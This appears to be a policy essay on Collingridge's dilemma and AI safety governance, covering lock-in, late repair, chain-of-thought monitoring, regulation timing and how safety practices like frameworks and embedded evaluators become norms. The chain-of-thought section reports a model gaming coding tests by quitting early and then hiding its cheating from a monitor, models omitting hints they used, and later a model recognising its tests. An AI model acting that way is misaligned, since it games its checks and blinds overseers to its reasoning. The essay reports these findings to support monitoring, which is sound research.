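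The urn is a simplified model in which customers ignore price and quality, firms can't advertise or sell at a loss to catch up, and nobody looks ahead. Balls never leave the urn, but companies retire old products, and AI developers replace their models within months. The model also doesn't let anyone start a new urn, though AI researchers did something like that when they abandoned other methods for neural networks. A lead that looks permanent within one kind of technology may disappear when people adopt another.

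Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, used a model to show that an economy can lock in the worse of two technologies. Puffert's *Path Dependence* gives the payoffs. The first user would get 10 from technology A and only 4 from technology B, but B improves faster as more people adopt it. Once 90 people have adopted a technology, the next user would get 19 if it is A and 31 if it is B. The first user sensibly chooses A, which makes A slightly better for the second user, who chooses it too, and nobody ever tries B.

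The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that people can foresee such traps. The owner of B, for example, could sell it below cost at first and recover the money later. They also questioned the most famous example, the QWERTY keyboard. Some of the evidence that the rival Dvorak layout was far better came from dubious experiments, and other studies put its advantage at only 2 to 6%. On their view, people who don't switch probably stay because switching would cost more than it is worth.

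Puffert replies that the important cases are those in which people can't foresee the payoffs, which is close to how Collingridge describes a new technology. The objection still matters for AI safety. If people can foresee a better design and have some way to act together, they can avoid lock-in even after a bad beginning, so an early start has to give them both. In 1886, railway companies in the southern United States followed a plan they had agreed on months before and moved the rails on more than 11,000 miles of track in about two days, so that their trains could run on northern lines.

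### Whether late repairs cost more

Barry Boehm, who studied large software projects at TRW in the 1970s, found that correcting an error after delivery could cost up to 100 times as much as correcting it while people were still deciding what the program should do. An early correction may only require rewriting a sentence in the requirements, while after delivery programmers may have to change the code, repeat the tests, revise the manuals and repair the customers' data.

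The figure became a rule of thumb, often repeated without its limits. In 2001 Boehm and Victor Basili wrote that for small, non-critical systems the ratio was closer to 5 to 1. They added that a good design could reduce it even in large, critical systems by confining likely changes to small, separate parts of the program. Collingridge had given much the same advice.

Tim Menzies and colleagues then looked for the effect in records from 171 software projects run between 2006 and 2014. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016), they reported that problems left until a later phase did not consistently or substantially take more effort to fix. They suggested that the effect might be a relic of older ways of working or occur only in certain kinds of project.

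Their result shows that problems don't always take more effort to fix when they are found later, but it is less reassuring about AI. The teams' engineers logged their time and looked for defects at every stage, and this discipline may have kept late problems small. The records also measured the effort of fixing problems, not the harm to users in the meantime. A bug that always takes an hour to fix can do much more damage once a million people depend on the program. Boehm's ratio and the lack of any increase in Menzies's projects are therefore both poor guides to how fast AI safety problems grow.

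The internet shows what late repair involves. In 1988 David Clark, one of its chief designers, published a list of the goals behind its main protocols. They included surviving the loss of equipment and keeping costs down, but not security against attackers. That November, a program written by a student, Robert Morris, spread to an estimated 6,000 computers, perhaps a tenth of those connected. Security specialists have been adding protection ever since.

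Some efforts to add security to the internet later worked, though slowly. Netscape introduced encryption for web pages in 1995, but in June 2017 only about 58% of page loads worldwide used it, according to Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that gives websites free encryption certificates. By February 2020 the share was 81%. Free certificates helped, and so did browser makers, who began warning users about unencrypted sites.

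The internet's routing system was harder to secure. Networks announce to one another which addresses they can reach, and for decades they mostly accepted these announcements without checking them. In 2008 Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan and accidentally took it offline in much of the world for about two hours. Engineers later built a system of signed records that lets networks check who may announce an address. By 2024 these records covered about half of all routes, and they still didn't verify the whole path the data would take.

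The difference depended more on who had to act than on the age of the flaw. The owner of a website can encrypt it alone, and visitors benefit at once. A network that signs its records gains protection only when other networks use them to reject false announcements. People can repair some early mistakes late, but repairs that require many parties to change together may take decades. If advanced AI arrives in ten years, a repair that takes as long as web encryption did would come too late.

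### Reading a model's reasoning

AI developers now face a choice of this kind. Many language models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A person or another AI can read this text and may notice a plan to cheat or do harm before the model acts on it. Developers encouraged models to reason in words because it improved their results, not as a safety measure.

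In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues from several AI companies and research institutes called monitoring a model's written reasoning a new but fragile opportunity. They gave two reasons why this reasoning can be informative. First, a transformer can do only a limited number of steps in a row before it produces the next piece of text, so for a sufficiently hard task it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Second, models tend to reason in plain language even when they don't need to, because they learned from human writing.

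In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues reported an experiment at OpenAI that shows what developers could lose if they can no longer read a model's reasoning. While learning to write programs, a reasoning model found ways to pass the tests without solving the problems, such as making a program quit before the tests ran. Its reasoning often included the plan to do this. A weaker model, GPT-4o, detected 95% of the systematic cheating when it had access to the reasoning, but only 60% with just the actions and final answers.

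The researchers then penalised the model whenever the monitor found a plan to cheat in its reasoning. This reduced cheating a little at first. With more training, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it, so the monitor no longer detected it. Baker and colleagues therefore advised developers not to train directly against what they find in the chain of thought, even if that means tolerating reasoning that looks bad. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, it had already said that it needed to avoid training the reasoning for policy compliance or user preferences.

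Korbak and colleagues listed other ways in which the reasoning could become unreadable:

- Developers who reward only correct final answers give a model no reason to keep its reasoning in ordinary language, and it may drift into a private shorthand.
- Training a model to give answers that look good may also teach it to write reasoning that looks good.
- New kinds of model might reason in long lists of numbers that never become words.

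The last of these could make the loss hard to reverse. If a company finds that a round of training has spoiled a model's reasoning, it can go back to an earlier version and lose weeks or months of work. But if models that reason without words prove cheaper or more capable, every company will be under pressure to adopt them. A company that wanted to return to readable reasoning would then have to sell a worse product unless its rivals returned too. Developers would be in much the same position as the networks that depend on one another to check routes.

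Readable reasoning is already an imperfect safeguard. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Using a hint takes so little thought that a model doesn't need to write about it. Complicated sabotage would probably require more written planning, which would make it easier to detect. But even then, monitoring works best on harmful plans that are hard for the model to carry out, and a more capable model will find fewer of them hard.

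Korbak and colleagues didn't claim to know how long the opportunity would last. They asked developers to measure how well monitors could read their models, publish the results and consider them when deciding how to train a model or whether to release it. The danger was mostly a forecast then, but fourteen months later, in September 2026, OpenAI reported that monitorability had fallen.

Collingridge's remedy is fairly easy to follow here. Developers can leave the reasoning alone and start training on it later if the precaution proves pointless. If they train on it first, they may not notice what they have lost, since the reasoning may look better than before. Under the precaution, models may reason in ways that embarrass the company or use more computing power than necessary. But developers can estimate these drawbacks now, which answers part of Croy's objection.

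### How much evidence rules need

Governments face the same dilemma when they decide whether to regulate. The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs and over 100 experts helped write, calls their version the "evidence dilemma". Its 2026 edition observes that AI's abilities change quickly, while evidence about its risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

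Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) argue in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that the case for strong intervention can weaken as evidence improves. They compare AI with a pandemic, in which closing borders does most good before the disease has spread, when officials know least about it. Once they know more, the measure may no longer work. The comparison holds for dangers that spread quickly and are hard to reverse, such as a stolen model that people can copy, but less well for a biased hiring program, which an employer can switch off.

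An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the effect of delay. Suppose a rule costs $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion of harm if a suspected danger is real. The government can act now, or wait until it knows for certain and then act only if it needs to. If p is the probability that the danger is real, and a late rule would prevent only half the harm, the average net benefits in billions of dollars are:

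acting now: 20p − 1
waiting: p × (10 − 1) = 9p

Acting now is better if p is above 1/11, or about 9%. If a late rule would still prevent 90% of the harm, the government should wait unless p is above 33%. If delay does no damage, the government should always wait for certainty. So how much evidence a rule needs depends on how much protection people lose while waiting for it.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warned against setting the standard of proof too high. They noted that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies had used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. AI companies also control much of the evidence about their own systems, so a government that waits for proof may be waiting for the companies to supply it. Casper and colleagues proposed 15 goals for rules meant primarily to produce information, including registering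 models, reporting incidents, allowing outside assessments and protecting whistleblowers.

In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, July 2025), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues put more weight on evidence as the basis for policy, but they also wanted governments to help produce it. They favoured testing before release, more openness about companies' safety practices, monitoring of harm after release and legal protection for outside researchers who look for faults in good faith.

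The two papers therefore disagree more about what governments should do while the evidence is still thin than about what to do next. Rules that produce information do well by Collingridge's standard, because a government can easily repeal a reporting duty if the reports prove useless. They also reduce the early ignorance that he took for granted. But a reporting duty doesn't stop anything harmful by itself. If officials learn from early reports in 2028 that a danger is real but then need four years to pass a law, the law may still come too late.

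More reports may not bring agreement, as the history of leaded petrol suggests. In an October 2026 essay for TIME, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argued for acting before the disputes about AI are settled. Experts' forecasts give his argument some support because they still differ by decades. A government that waits for experts to agree could still be waiting when the development of AI settles the question. Persistent disagreement is a reason not to wait for consensus, but it doesn't help a government choose a rule, and a badly chosen rule may be worse than none.

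### Rules that come too early

Rules can become entrenched too. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 limited self-propelled road vehicles to 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. Parliament had heavy steam engines in mind. It dropped the flag in 1878 but kept the low speed limits and the walker, and these rules also applied to the first motor cars. Parliament did not exempt light vehicles until 1896. This history complicates Collingridge's example of 1908, because Parliament had regulated the car before it existed and had guarded against the wrong dangers.

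The European Union's AI Act ran into a similar difficulty over a shorter period. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, with rules based mainly on how an AI system was used, such as in hiring or education. The proposal had no special rules for general-purpose models, which can be used for many different purposes. After ChatGPT appeared, legislators negotiated new duties for these models. If they had already passed the original proposal, they would have had to amend the law to add those duties.

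Their revision could also go out of date. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Training computation was a reasonable sign of ability when models improved mainly through larger training runs. Developers have since found that a model also does better when it uses more computing power on each answer, which the threshold doesn't count. The Commission can change the number without a new act, so the threshold should be easier to correct than the 1865 speed limits were.

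Eguiluz and colleagues defend the AI Act as an answer to Collingridge, chiefly because it lets companies test systems under a regulator's supervision before selling them. They also reject the idea that regulation holds back innovation, citing aviation. In 1959 a passenger in the United States or Canada had a 1 in 25,000 chance of a fatal crash on each departure. In recent years the chance in the United States or the European Union has been about 1 in 29 million. But better engines and instruments account for some of that improvement, and aviation regulators learned many of their rules from crashes. The example shows that an industry can thrive under strict rules, but it is weaker support for writing those rules before accidents happen.

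The American government took the opposite view in its AI Action Plan of 2025, which warned against smothering AI in bureaucracy "at this early stage". That is a poor argument on its own because, according to Collingridge's dilemma, the early stage is also when change is easiest. The argument is stronger if early rules would be hard to remove. In the invented example, if an early rule is so hard to repeal that it costs $3 billion, while a well-informed late one still costs $1 billion and prevents half the harm, the probability needed to justify acting now rises from 9% to 27%.

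The drawback of making rules easy to repeal is that a government can drop them without showing that they failed. Kolt and colleagues compare how several governments' AI rules can be changed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on their most powerful models, and a president could revise or revoke it at will. President Trump revoked it in January 2025 without any finding that the reports were useless. The EU's AI Act will be difficult to amend as a whole, so a change of government can't remove it as easily, but its mistakes may also last longer.

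Kolt and colleagues also note that none of the rules they compare specify what information should lead to a change. They don't think this is necessarily a fault, since nobody can write a detailed rule for every possibility. But legislators could give an early rule an expiry date, or name a few test results that would tighten or relax it. They would then have to defend the rule again using what they had learned since, and opponents would have to argue against it again on the same basis.

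## How a safety practice becomes a norm

When California passed a law on frontier AI in September 2025, the companies it covered were already familiar with much of what it required. An outside group had proposed the main practice, one developer had adopted it, others had copied it, and sixteen had promised it together at a summit. A practice that spreads this way can become a norm, something members of a group expect of one another whether or not a law requires it. A legislature can then write the norm into law. If the process takes years, people who want a rule in force when advanced AI arrives have to start years beforehand. The practice also has to last until then, and some are dropped earlier.

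### The norm life cycle

The usual account of how a practice becomes a norm comes from political science and concerns governments. Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998) divides the life of a norm into three stages. In the first, emergence, campaigners called norm entrepreneurs try to persuade governments to accept a new standard. Henry Dunant, a Swiss businessman, did this after he saw wounded soldiers left without care at the Battle of Solferino in 1859. His campaign led to the Red Cross and the first Geneva Convention.

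Many new standards get no further. If enough governments accept one, a cascade begins, in which others adopt it quickly because they want foreign governments to think well of them. In the last stage, internalisation, people follow the norm out of habit; few governments, for example, still debate whether women should vote.

Finnemore and Sikkink estimated that a cascade seldom starts before about a third of all states have adopted the norm. For example, about 60 states supported a ban on anti-personnel landmines by May 1997, and more than 120 signed a treaty that December. Finnemore and Sikkink added that some states are critical, because the norm can't achieve its purpose without them.

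This fits frontier developers badly. There are nearly 200 states but only a handful of companies at the frontier, so a third of them may be two companies. Nearly every one is critical, since a single company can build the model that all the others have agreed not to build. A government usually survives adopting a norm its neighbours reject, but a developer that delays a model can lose customers to a rival within weeks. Internalisation is also harder, because AI engineers need no licence and a company can rewrite its safety policy whenever its leaders agree to. Doctors and lawyers, by contrast, learn their profession's norms in training and can lose their licences for breaking them.

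Companies have something like a government's wish for esteem. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done so, but he gives no figures. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) likes the tactic but suggests in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that some recruits may praise the practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Rivals would then overestimate how much the practice matters to the people they hope to hire.

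### Two cases from biology

Biologists have twice tried to restrain their own research early, with different results. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* about recombinant DNA, the new technique of joining genes from different organisms. They asked scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied with the request.

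About 150 people met at Asilomar in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched its estimated danger. For riskier experiments, researchers would use sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the agreement into guidelines in June 1976, with four levels of physical containment. Anyone who broke the guidelines could lose NIH funding. Congress considered several bills over the next two years and passed none. The NIH relaxed the guidelines as researchers gained experience without a known accident.

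The second case concerned changes to human embryos that later generations would inherit. In March 2015, after the invention of the gene-editing tool CRISPR, two groups of scientists warned against making such changes in patients. Berg belonged to one of the groups. That December, an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to go ahead until researchers had dealt with the safety questions and society broadly agreed. In November 2018, He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to resist HIV. A third edited child was born later. Several American scientists had known something of his plans, but none had made them public.

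In 1974 only a few laboratories could do recombinant DNA experiments, and inventors of the technique were among those who signed the letter calling for a short pause followed by a meeting. A single public agency paid for most of the American work. By 2018 CRISPR was cheap and fertility clinics all over the world could handle embryos. The 2015 summit on gene editing had set conditions for using edited embryos but appointed nobody to judge whether a scientist had met them. Chinese rules from 2003 prohibited what He Jiankui did but carried no criminal penalty. The first scientist to create a gene-edited baby could also expect to become famous.

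The gene-editing norm survived He Jiankui's breach. Other scientists condemned him, a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, and China made implanting edited embryos a crime. By 2025, no other scientist had publicly claimed the birth of a gene-edited baby. A norm can therefore survive a breach, and even become stronger, if the breach does limited harm. This offers little reassurance about advanced AI, because one developer's breach might cause the disaster the norm was meant to prevent.

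As with recombinant DNA, few organisations can do frontier AI work. But as with gene editing, the first to succeed can gain a great deal, and no single funder can punish developers that ignore a norm. Berg's colleagues gave up seven months of experiments when hardly anyone was making money from them, whereas a frontier developer that stops loses revenue and may fall behind its competitors.

### Model cards and staged release

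The table shows how far five AI safety practices have got.

| Practice | First proposal | First major adopter | Joint commitment | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a document on each model's abilities and limits | 2018–19 | Google, 2019 | White House commitments, 2023 | EU and California, 2025 |
| Releasing a model in stages | 2019 | OpenAI, 2019 | None | None |
| Stating the possible harms of a research paper | 2018 | NeurIPS conference, 2020 | None | None |
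| Publishing a safety framework | 2023 | Anthropic, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | EU and California, 2025 |
| Giving outside evaluators a place inside the company | 2026 | Anthropic, 2026 | White House Accord, 2026, for outside auditors | None |

Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the model card in a paper for a January 2019 conference. A model card is a short document describing who built a model, what it is for and how well it works for different groups of people. One of their examples was a program that detects smiles in photographs, which they tested separately on men and women and on older and younger faces.

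Model cards spread easily because they took little effort to write and helped developers who wanted others to use their models. Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, displayed them on the models' main pages. In 2024 Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 cards from the site and found that developers usually described the training but filled in the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact much less often.

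Frontier developers expanded the idea into the system card, which covers a model and the filters and other safeguards around it. OpenAI's March 2023 card for GPT-4 ran to about 60 pages and described testers' attempts to get dangerous help from the model. Anthropic's model cards and risk reports now run to hundreds of pages, but length doesn't guarantee completeness. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

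Companies have also chosen when to publish model cards. Google gave users access to Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. Developers' average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers compile, was 58 out of 100 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025, although the compilers had revised the questions in between. People now expect documentation and criticize developers when a model card is missing, but developers still largely decide what the card contains.

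Staged release began with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use the largest version to mass-produce spam and false news, so it published a small version first and larger ones in May, August and November. Critics accused the company of seeking publicity and of keeping the model from academics who could have studied it. In August two recent graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy of the full model, trained with about $50,000 of computing. When OpenAI released the original, it reported no strong evidence of misuse.

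GPT-2 was probably too weak to justify withholding it, and a copy made elsewhere showed that one company's restraint could delay others by only a few months. But the episode gave OpenAI practice in holding a model back. It offered its next model, GPT-3, only through its own servers, so it could cut off abusers and charge for use. OpenAI probably kept restricting access because doing so suited its business. Meta and several Chinese developers had different commercial incentives and kept publishing models that anyone could download.

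By 2026 the precaution was easier to justify. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release between February and June because of its hacking abilities. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei later wrote that this had probably used up much of a lead of several months. That September, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to selected customers first, AFP reported. After seven years of practice, neither company had to invent the idea under pressure, but there was still no agreement on which models need it.

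### A norm that weakened

In 2018 Brent Hecht and colleagues proposed that reviewers of computing research should expect authors to discuss the harm their work might do. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, adopted a similar idea in 2020, requiring a broader impact statement in every paper. The organisers later reported that about 9% of submissions left it out and the average statement was 168 words long.

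Priyanka Nanayakkara and colleagues (2021) read 300 of these statements and found that they varied widely in how specific they were and how certain the authors claimed to be. Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues (2022) collected the statements from all the accepted papers and concluded that such a requirement needs better incentives, clearer guidance, and community discussion of the results. Authors had gained little by writing a thoughtful statement instead of a vague one.

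The organisers dropped the requirement after one year, and in 2021 they only encouraged authors to discuss negative effects, giving them a checklist and ethical guidelines instead. They kept the ethics reviews, which had begun in 2020 and could lead to a paper's rejection. A team including Nanayakkara studied 231 of the 2021 statements and the public ethics reviews. Authors disagreed about whether they could do anything about the harms they described, and about who should. Some passed the responsibility to whoever used their work.

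So the conference kept part of the norm by shifting responsibility from authors to reviewers, who had some power to enforce it. The statements failed to become a habit even though, unlike a safety framework, they threatened nobody's profits. The conference had imposed them on thousands of authors at once, many of whom saw no connection between a mathematical result and society. Finnemore and Sikkink's first stage, persuading people that the new standard is right, had hardly begun.

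### The safety framework

A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules linking what its models can do to the safeguards they need. In 2023 ARC Evals, a non-profit that tested models for dangerous abilities and later became METR, urged companies to write such rules. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September, with advice from ARC Evals. ARC Evals set out the general idea a week later.

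Anthropic's policy sorted models into AI safety levels based on laboratory biosafety levels. The biosafety levels descend from the containment levels the NIH introduced after Asilomar. Anthropic placed its models at the time at level 2. Level 3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of acting on their own. Anthropic promised to test a model each time its effective training computation grew fourfold, and to pause if a model reached the next level before the matching safeguards were ready.

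This design was appealing because people who disagreed about how soon advanced AI would arrive could still accept it. Someone who thought dangerous models were decades away would expect the rule to impose no burden for decades. The rule also resembles an agreement Katja Grace describes, in which people agree long before there is any fire to leave a building when the alarm rings.

OpenAI published its own version, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. A few days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies from several countries, including Zhipu AI of China, agreed to publish frameworks by February 2025. They promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. Four more companies joined later. By the end of 2025, METR counted 12 that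 had published a framework.

Governments had a large part in this apparent cascade. Britain had asked companies to publish safety policies before its November 2023 summit, and it organised the Seoul commitments with South Korea. Companies knew that regulation was possible and that a refusal would be public. They wanted a good reputation, but that motive is hard to separate from their wish to influence the law.

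In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice describing how providers of the most capable general-purpose models can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to write a safety framework, apply it and report to the EU's AI Office. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still meet the duties in the Act. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

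California made some AI safety practices law after an earlier bill failed. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. A year later he signed a milder bill, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also bars them from punishing employees who report dangers. A violation can cost up to $1 million.

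New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar, and Illinois legislators took up the same approach in SB 315. As Business Standard notes, the California and New York laws require companies to publish frameworks and report serious incidents but don't limit how fast models can improve. In Congress, members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, it would require companies to publish and follow a framework if they have over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in development spending over three years. The very largest would also have to hire a licensed outside body to assess every six months whether the framework was good enough.

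### Whether companies kept their promises

Several groups have checked how far developers honour their voluntary commitments. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about eight promises made to the White House starting in 2023. OpenAI came first with 83%, but the average was 53%. On protecting model weights, the numbers that a thief would need to copy a model, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Those 11 had published no evidence of protecting their weights, though they may still have done so. But a promise does little to reassure rivals if outsiders can't tell whether it was kept.

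In late 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues graded the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria, mostly drawn from risk management in other industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Companies had adopted the practice of publishing a framework faster than they had adopted the best measures in one another's frameworks. A framework that combined the best parts of all 12 would have scored 52%, so companies could have improved a good deal just by copying one another.

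Some companies had also left themselves ways to withdraw from their commitments. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) points to OpenAI's revised framework of April 2025, which lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Among other conditions, OpenAI would have to announce the change and keep its own safeguards stricter than the competitor's. In a cascade, each company that adopts a practice makes the next more likely to follow. Even with its conditions, the clause can reverse this process, because a single defector gives the others permission to loosen their rules.

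Anthropic went further on February 24, 2026, when version 3.0 of its policy took effect and dropped the promise to pause whenever safeguards weren't ready. According to Semafor, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, told TIME that it made little sense to keep such commitments alone while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic replaced the promise with a published plan for safety work and regular risk reports.

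The first adopter had abandoned the strictest part of the norm less than two and a half years after introducing it. Kaplan's reason is the one Finnemore and Sikkink's account would suggest for a norm that critical members had not adopted. It also suggests that the promise was easy to make in 2023 because Anthropic's models were nowhere near the level that would trigger it. People who expect that a rule won't constrain them for decades may accept it sincerely and still drop it when it constrains them sooner.

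California's law had been in force for less than eight weeks and didn't prevent the change. It requires developers to follow their published frameworks but lets them change a framework if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. Anthropic had also written a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy SB 53. Mowshowitz thinks this shows that a company will write one set of rules for the law and another "for real". A kinder reading is that lawyers advise companies to promise only what they must once promises are enforceable. On either reading, turning the norm into law gave companies a reason to separate their ambitions from their legal duties.

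### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, seven months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic offered a different kind of commitment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that each frontier developer admit embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access like an employee's. They would check whether the company followed its own rules, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. He compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

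Anthropic committed at once. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. On 29 September, 17 days after the essay appeared, six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that covered internal controls and outside auditors. The safety framework had taken eight months to go from its first adopter to a joint commitment. People had argued for outside audits for years, and the July break-ins had made the case more urgent.

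The details were harder to agree on. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had wanted significant control over what the evaluators published, partly to protect trade secrets. Under the arrangement Anthropic then announced, six METR employees have desks in its offices and can use its internal systems much as its own risk assessors do. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may dispute these in public as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

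Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic planned three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, need its approval to publish. Anthropic also chooses its evaluators, whereas a bank can't choose its supervisors. Mowshowitz thinks the result falls short of the original promise. Still, within weeks METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. Outsiders could not have made this finding before.

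Access also doesn't give evaluators the power to stop a release. OpenAI released Astra even though, according to 80,000 Hours, outside testers had told the company they couldn't establish whether the model was safe. One reason was that the model identified about half of its tests as tests.

### The fourteen-day wait

Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, argued that Congress should require embedded evaluators, risk assessments and outside tests, and should create a power to block models whose safeguards lag behind their abilities. His most novel idea was a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. After finishing a much more capable model, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. Anthropic began with a trial wait of 14 days, during which it may use the new model for safety and security work but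 not for research on making later models more capable.

Suppose a company completes a new model every 120 days and each one starts helping with the next as soon as it is ready. If development can't go on without the new model, a rule requiring a 14-day wait before that use would lengthen the cycle by about 12%, and a 90-day wait by 75%. In practice the effect would be smaller, because researchers could carry on with the previous model. But the wait matters more as development speeds up. If AI shortened the rest of the cycle to almost nothing and each model still needed the last, the company could complete at most 365/w generations a year, where w is the wait in days. That is about 26 a year with a 14-day wait, 6 with a 60-day wait and 4 with a 90-day wait.

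The rule therefore requires little today and would be a real constraint only if self-improvement became very fast, much as the pause promise required little in 2023. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* attributes the choice of 14 days, rather than the recommended 60 to 90, to commercial pressure and adds that Anthropic may lengthen the wait. The exemption for safety work will also be hard to police because safety research can have commercial value. RLHF, for example, began as safety research and made chatbots much easier to sell.

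Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January. A blogger at Tech Trenches objected that nobody outside the company had seen the original date, and that its share prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in October. The blogger also doubted that outsiders could verify the 14-day wait. METR's staff are in a position to check both claims, if their agreement allows them to report what they find. Verification matters more than Anthropic's sincerity for spreading a norm among rivals, since OpenAI has no reason to match a delay it can't confirm.

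### OpenAI's reply

A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. People could raise these limits as safety methods improve. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. At the first, it would have to show that people could still monitor the model, a concern that the earlier warnings about readable reasoning had raised.

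OpenAI wants to define the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to each piece of text that actually comes next, its perplexity over N pieces is:

perplexity = e^(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

A model that always gives the right continuation a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. A better model that gives it 1/2 has a perplexity of 2. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but it depends on the text and on how the developer divides that text into pieces. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that companies' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A limit based on perplexity could go out of date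 in the same way as the EU's threshold for training computation.

The companies differ most over who should enforce the rules. Amodei wants government agencies or licensed testers to be able to stop a model. OpenAI's statement relies on standards shared by developers, and doesn't specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke them. OpenAI complained that it had paused in September without knowing whether other laboratories applied similar standards. That describes the problem well, but it supports Amodei's solution more than OpenAI's.

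Others want a law that goes beyond either proposal. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s Not Enough* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Voluntary norms about evaluators and waiting periods are a distraction if such a ban is the right policy, but they may be the only restraint available for some years if Congress won't pass it.

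### What the early start bought

Some law on general-purpose AI would almost certainly have come even without the safety framework. The European Parliament voted for duties on developers of these models in June 2023, three months before Anthropic published its policy. ChatGPT had influenced legislators more than any company's example had. In the United States, President Biden's October 2023 order and the first California bill also responded to a public debate much wider than the companies' own rules.

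The early practice had more influence on what the laws contain. Legislators in Sacramento and officials in Brussels could require a framework because several already existed, along with staff who knew how to write them. Companies found it hard to call the requirement impossible when they were already meeting a similar one. A state law was in force a little over two years after the first company adopted a framework, roughly the time biologists took to get from Berg's letter to the NIH guidelines. It is uncertain whether the early practice saved any time, since nobody can observe how long a legislature would have taken to design a rule from scratch.

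The early start may also have made the law weaker. SB 53 adopted the companies' format and let them choose their own thresholds, while the governor vetoed the bill that would have set a general duty of care. Industry opposition might have stopped that bill anyway. But when a familiar and modest practice is available, legislators can write it into law and feel that they have acted. That practice then becomes the baseline, and people who want stricter rules have to argue against something that appears to work.

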